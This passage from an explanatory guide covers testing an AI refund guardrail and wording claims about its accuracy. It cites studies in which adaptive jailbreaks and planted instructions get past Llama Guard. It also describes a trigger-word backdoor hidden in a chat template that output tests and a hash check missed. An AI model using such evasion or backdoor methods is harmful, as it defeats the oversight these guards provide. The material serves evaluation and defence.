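
| Score | Refunds allowed | Labelled | Each stands for | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
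| 0.20 to 0.50 | 9,000 | 300 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Below 0.20 | 90,000 | 200 | 450 | 0 | 0 |

The guardrail missed an estimated 54 improper refunds. If staff confirmed 200 of the flagged refunds were improper, the estimated detection rate is 200 / (200 + 54), or 79%.

The last row is a serious weakness, however, because finding no misses in 200 labels is compatible with a miss share of up to 1.5%, or about 1,350 improper refunds in that band. The detection rate could then be as low as 12%. Labelling 3,000 refunds from this band and finding no misses would reduce that upper limit to about 90 improper refunds and raise the lower limit on the detection rate to 58%, before accounting for uncertainty in the other two bands. The low-score band needs many labels because it includes the frauds that the guard model doesn't detect at all. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified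 Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends sampling within separate bands for a similar reason, to protect against scores that don't reflect the true risk.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used this method to check a model that finds mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. The researchers labelled many reports with scores between 0.30 and 0.95, but only 25 with scores below 0.30. The model missed one report, which represented 4.9 reports, and the 27 it correctly marked as negative represented about 1,477. On these figures the model looks very accurate, but the result depends heavily on the 25 low-scoring reports.

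The labels have to be very accurate when misses are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break the rules and a language model wrongly labels only 0.1% of the harmless ones as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. The shop could have a language model label the sample first, but a person should check every miss it reports and some of the refunds it clears. A labeller closely related to the guard model may also overlook the same frauds.

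### What a small team can leave out

A shop with two developers can't pay for 1,700 hours of attacks and doesn't need to. Some steps take almost no work: the stand-in tests, the frozen configuration, the four runs with known answers, shadow mode, and the test refund in production. Most of the work is labelling, which takes 25 hours for 300 refunds at five minutes each. A team can leave out the steps that take more work if it also gives up the claims that depend on them.

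| What the team leaves out | What it then must not claim |
|---|---|
| 300 independent harmful cases | A miss rate below 1% |
| 3,000 independent harmless cases | A false positive rate below 0.1% |
| Runs with the real agent | That customers complete as many tasks as before |
| Testers who adapt | That the guardrail resists people who try to get round it |
| Labels on allowed refunds | Any detection rate in live use |

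Working alone with an AI system as collaborator, Wu labelled 24 past incidents and stated that 16 of them could not be detected from the system's output alone. Wu also logged ten silent failures of the detector itself. For live operation, Wu claimed only that in 12 days the detector had produced no flood of false alarms, had not disturbed the quality scores and had added no model costs. Even 12 days without any false alarms would be compatible with a false alarm on up to 22% of days, if the days are independent.

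## How should the claim be worded, and when does it stop holding?

The claim should name the system the developer tested, the data, the result with its uncertainty, and what the developer did not test. It stops holding when something that could alter the result changes, such as the guard model, its prompt, the agent or the product's users. Tests of a system's output often miss such changes, so the developer also has to check that the system in use is still the one described in the claim.

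### One guardrail, four claims

The shop can claim a little more after each round of tests. It could publish the following claims, in which the version numbers and some of the results are invented.

- Stand-in only. "We replaced the guard model with a script that returned prepared answers. Version 8 of our refund code sent nothing to the payment service after a block, an error, a ten-second delay or an unreadable reply. No trained model took part, so this test gives no detection rate."
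- Real guard model, offline. "Guard model 2.3, with prompt 14 and a threshold of 0.70, flagged 40 of 50 improper refunds (80%, 95% interval 67% to 89%) and 19 of 950 proper ones (2.0%, interval 1.3% to 3.1%). Our staff labelled these refunds, all from March and all in English. We did not test the guard model with our support agent or against people trying to get round it."
- Whole system. "We connected the same guardrail to version 5 of our support agent and a test payment service. Staff posed as dishonest customers in 60 conversations and got an improper refund in 9 (15%, interval 8% to 26%). Of 200 honest conversations, 186 ended with the right refund (93%, interval 89% to 96%), compared with 192 without the guardrail. Staff followed scripts and did not adapt to refusals."
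- Live traffic. "In September, the same system stopped an estimated 79% of improper refunds. The true figure could be as low as 12%, because we labelled only 200 of the 90,000 lowest-scoring refunds that it allowed. It also held up 2.0% of proper refunds. We have not paid outsiders to attack it."

The first claim has no interval because the test covered every kind of verdict the code can receive, not a sample. The fourth has the most relevant evidence but sounds the weakest, so someone writing a sales page will prefer the 80% from the second. That is fine if they also say that the 80% comes from 50 refunds in March. It also helps to write "flagged 80%" rather than "flags 80%", because the present tense turns a test result into a forecast.

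The claim should name the test data because the same guard can produce very different figures on different attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence for agents with several others, including Llama Guard 3. On an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama Guard cut the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. For instructions planted in the data the agent reads, the rate was 49.0% without the guard and 49.3% with it. For AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the agent's replies, the rate fell only from 98.0% to 97.9%. "Llama Guard stops about nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed" would be true of the first test but badly wrong for the other two.

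### Naming the component that gave the verdicts

The software Le and colleagues used has two settings for Llama Guard. One calls Meta's trained classifier, and the other uses a template to take an ordinary chat model through Llama Guard's 13 categories of harm. They state that all published runs used the trained classifier and that the template is only for smoke tests, which are quick checks that a program runs at all.

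The shop's situation differs slightly, because its stand-in is deterministic while the template calls a language model, and Llama Guard is a rival defence in the study rather than the one it proposes. But the risk is the same. Without that sentence in the appendix, a reader couldn't tell whether the figures under "Llama Guard 3" came from Llama Guard. The shop can likewise identify its classifier by saving the name with every test result, and it can make its reporting script reject detection rates from a stand-in.

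The claim should also specify whether the system allows or blocks an action when a check fails to return a usable answer. Le and colleagues report that their set-up for another rival, DRIFT, allows a tool call when the validating model's reply is unreadable, to avoid blocking too much. A fail-closed version, which would block such calls, might have stopped more attacks but completed fewer tasks.

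### What mathematics rules out

Some claims are too strong for any amount of testing to support. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly sort every possible text into forbidden and permitted.

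If there is an algorithm for the policy, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose a perfect guard exists and we want to know whether a certain text is forbidden. We search through prompts and random seeds until the model produces that text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any text. Then we read the guard's verdict. The search and the guard together are an algorithm for the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, the perfect guard can't exist either.

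A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but "block every program that would ever do something harmful" is not, because a program can run some other computation first and do harm only if it finishes, and no algorithm can tell for every computation whether it will finish. Under a policy like this, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted ones. The paper describes several of these results as close to known ones.

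The theorem sets no minimum error rate for a guard in use, because infinitely many texts can together be extremely rare. Amer and colleagues show this with a guard that works from a finite list. For any pattern of use and any small probability δ, some finite set of texts covers more than 1 − δ of what the model produces. A guard that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden text, and the chance that it blocks a permitted one is below δ. This proves that such guards exist, but for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build them for every finite set.

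The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with a maximum reply length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to find it. The shop's guard model is limited by missing facts, since the refund record doesn't show whether the kettle arrived broken. Undecidability isn't the limit, because the records are short.

A low average error rate gives little protection against someone who looks for the errors. If an adversary makes a share α of all requests, succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per request is at least ασλ. For example, if one refund request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster who gets £60 half the time, the shop loses at least 3p per request on average, however accurate the guardrail is on everyone else.

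The shop can still make exact promises about actions that its code can detect and block, such as never sending a refund to a card that isn't on record, but it can't promise that it will never pay an improper refund. For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, and the pattern of use and kind of adversary that the rate assumes.

### Is the deployed system the one in the claim?

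Even a careful claim about guard model 2.3 doesn't apply if the product runs something else. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested whether people who see only a system's outputs would notice a change. They divided an agent into six parts: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the document search, the supporting software and the code that edits the final text. They changed one part at a time, mostly in ways that left the tested answers acceptable, and had several evaluators accept or reject the outputs on 120 synthetic tasks. Three pairs of models and three repetitions gave 7,560 scored examples.

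They also tried an identity check. Without using the outputs, it computes a hash for each part (a short code that changes if the part's contents change) and compares it with the hash on record.

| Evaluator | Accepted from the original system | Accepted from altered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |
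| Identity check | 100% | 0% |

The strongest judge accepted the most outputs from altered systems. Su and colleagues say this is because a better judge recognises correct answers more reliably, and most of the altered systems still gave correct answers. But two language-model judges and some rules are weak evidence for a general trend. Asking GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering didn't help, as it flagged 54.0% of outputs from the original system and 52.6% from the system with an altered prompt.

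The identity check was bound to score perfectly, because every alteration changed a part that it hashed. When the researchers raised the temperature, which it didn't hash, from 0 to 0.7, a third of the outputs changed and the check still passed. It also flagged harmless edits, such as a reworded prompt that left every decision the same. A mismatch is therefore a reason for the shop to review a change, but it doesn't show that the change is dangerous.

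The most worrying alteration was an instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared in the request. On ordinary test questions, the altered Qwen2.5-7B system made the same decisions as the original every time. On 58 requests with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful, compared with 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The identity check detected the instruction in the prompt but missed it in the chat template, the file that formats messages for the model, because the template wasn't on the list of parts to hash. With the instruction in the template, 86% of the triggered outputs were harmful.

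Su and colleagues also show a limit on what output tests can find. If an alteration changes the distribution of outputs by an average of ε per request, then N random tests can improve the chance of telling the two systems apart by at most Nε, which is zero when ε = 0. For a trigger that appears in one request in 10,000, 500 random tests add at most five percentage points.

They propose publishing the hashes next to the score, with a list of what they cover and how the developer obtained them. The study tested only models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters, on mostly synthetic tasks, and an attacker who can forge the record would defeat the check. For the shop, ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger worry than attackers, and a hash catches mistakes just as well. If a developer edits prompt 14, the shop will know the same day that its published figures describe a different prompt.

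A shop that rents its guard model from a provider can't hash the model's weights, and the version name may stay the same after an update. Guessing the model from its answers is unreliable. A test with 40 specially chosen questions was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The shop could send the same 200 saved refunds to the guard model every day and investigate if more verdicts change than usual. This would catch large updates but might miss one that affects only unusual refunds.

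### Which changes require which tests

Even a change that looks like an improvement can make results worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tried five versions of a prompt on two small language models. When the task was to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them properly, adding general-purpose rules to the user's prompt cut Qwen 2.5's passes from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. Firmer instructions about the output format improved both models' results on a different task, extracting data in a strict format. The study is small and doesn't test guardrails, but changing a guard model's prompt could also make its results unexpectedly worse.

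Commey treats every prompt change or model update as a reason to retest, and suggests keeping 50 to 200 cases for this. A set that small would reveal a collapse like Qwen's but probably not a fall in the shop's detection rate from 80% to 75%, so passing the quick check doesn't show that the published figure still holds.

Changing the agent matters even if the guard model stays the same. Le and colleagues ran X-Teaming, another attack that adapts to the agent's replies, against three agent models with and without Llama Guard 3.

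| Agent model | Attacks that succeeded without a guard | With Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.1% | 15.6% |

Llama Guard prevented nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Kimi K3, but only about one in 20 of those against GLM-5.2. A developer who switched from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.2 could not reuse a claim about how much the guard helps.

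The next table lists the tests that each change in the shop requires. "Code tests" use the stand-in classifier to check what the code does with each possible verdict.

| What changes | What to run again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model version | Threshold choice, labelled refunds, whole system, shadow mode | Code tests, if they cover every reply the new model can give |
| Guard model's prompt | The same, plus a count of unreadable replies | Code tests, on the same condition |
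| Threshold | Code test at the new value, both error rates on refunds not used to choose it, whole system, reviewers' workload | The guard model's saved scores |
| Agent model | Labelled refunds proposed by the new agent, whole system, adaptive attacks | Code tests |
| New tool | Code tests for the new route, labelled cases for the tool, whole system | The guard model's scores on old cases, if its prompt is the same |
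| New language or user group | Labelled refunds, whole system and shadow mode for that group | Results for existing groups, reported separately |
| Refund policy | New labels, then every error rate | Enforcement after a block |
| Parser or payment code | Code tests, whole system, the test refund in production | The guard model's raw replies to saved prompts |

The studies of domain shift found that a guard model can keep its average score while failing badly on particular requests, so a new language needs its own row. When the shop opens in France, the claim for refund requests in English still holds, but it doesn't cover refund requests in French.

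The shop's live claim can stop holding even if nobody there changes the system, because fraudsters learn which stories work and a new product can bring in customers who write differently. The shop could therefore put an end date on the claim, perhaps three months after the last sample, and label new refunds before renewing it.

### Who can hold a developer to the wording?

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that advertises an accuracy figure without evidence. In April 2025, it announced a complaint against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado claimed to have developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned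 to classify only academic text effectively.

The FTC does not say where the 98% came from. If it came from academic text, a claim limited to academic text might have been defensible. The same mismatch occurs when a shop tests on refunds it invented and advertises the result for all refunds.

Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* (Goodman and Metrey, 2025) dates the final order to August 2025. Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its AI detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. CyberScoop reports that the company must also retract its public claims about the tool's effectiveness. Workado must keep the evidence for any new claims, email eligible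 customers about the settlement, and file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years.

The order binds only Workado, which risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. But the complaint was based on a broader law against unfair or deceptive acts or practices, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). A company selling a guard model in the US could face a similar complaint if it advertised a stand-in's detection rate as the product's.

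The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closer to describing good testing. It calls for developers to measure performance under conditions similar to those of deployment and to document the limits of the results. Following it is voluntary unless something else, such as a contract, requires it.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay these duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Su and colleagues observe that both the Act and the US framework assume a deployment that someone can identify and trace,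 which an accuracy figure alone doesn't provide. A refund guardrail probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so its developer is more likely to have to defend the wording under advertising law or a customer's contract.
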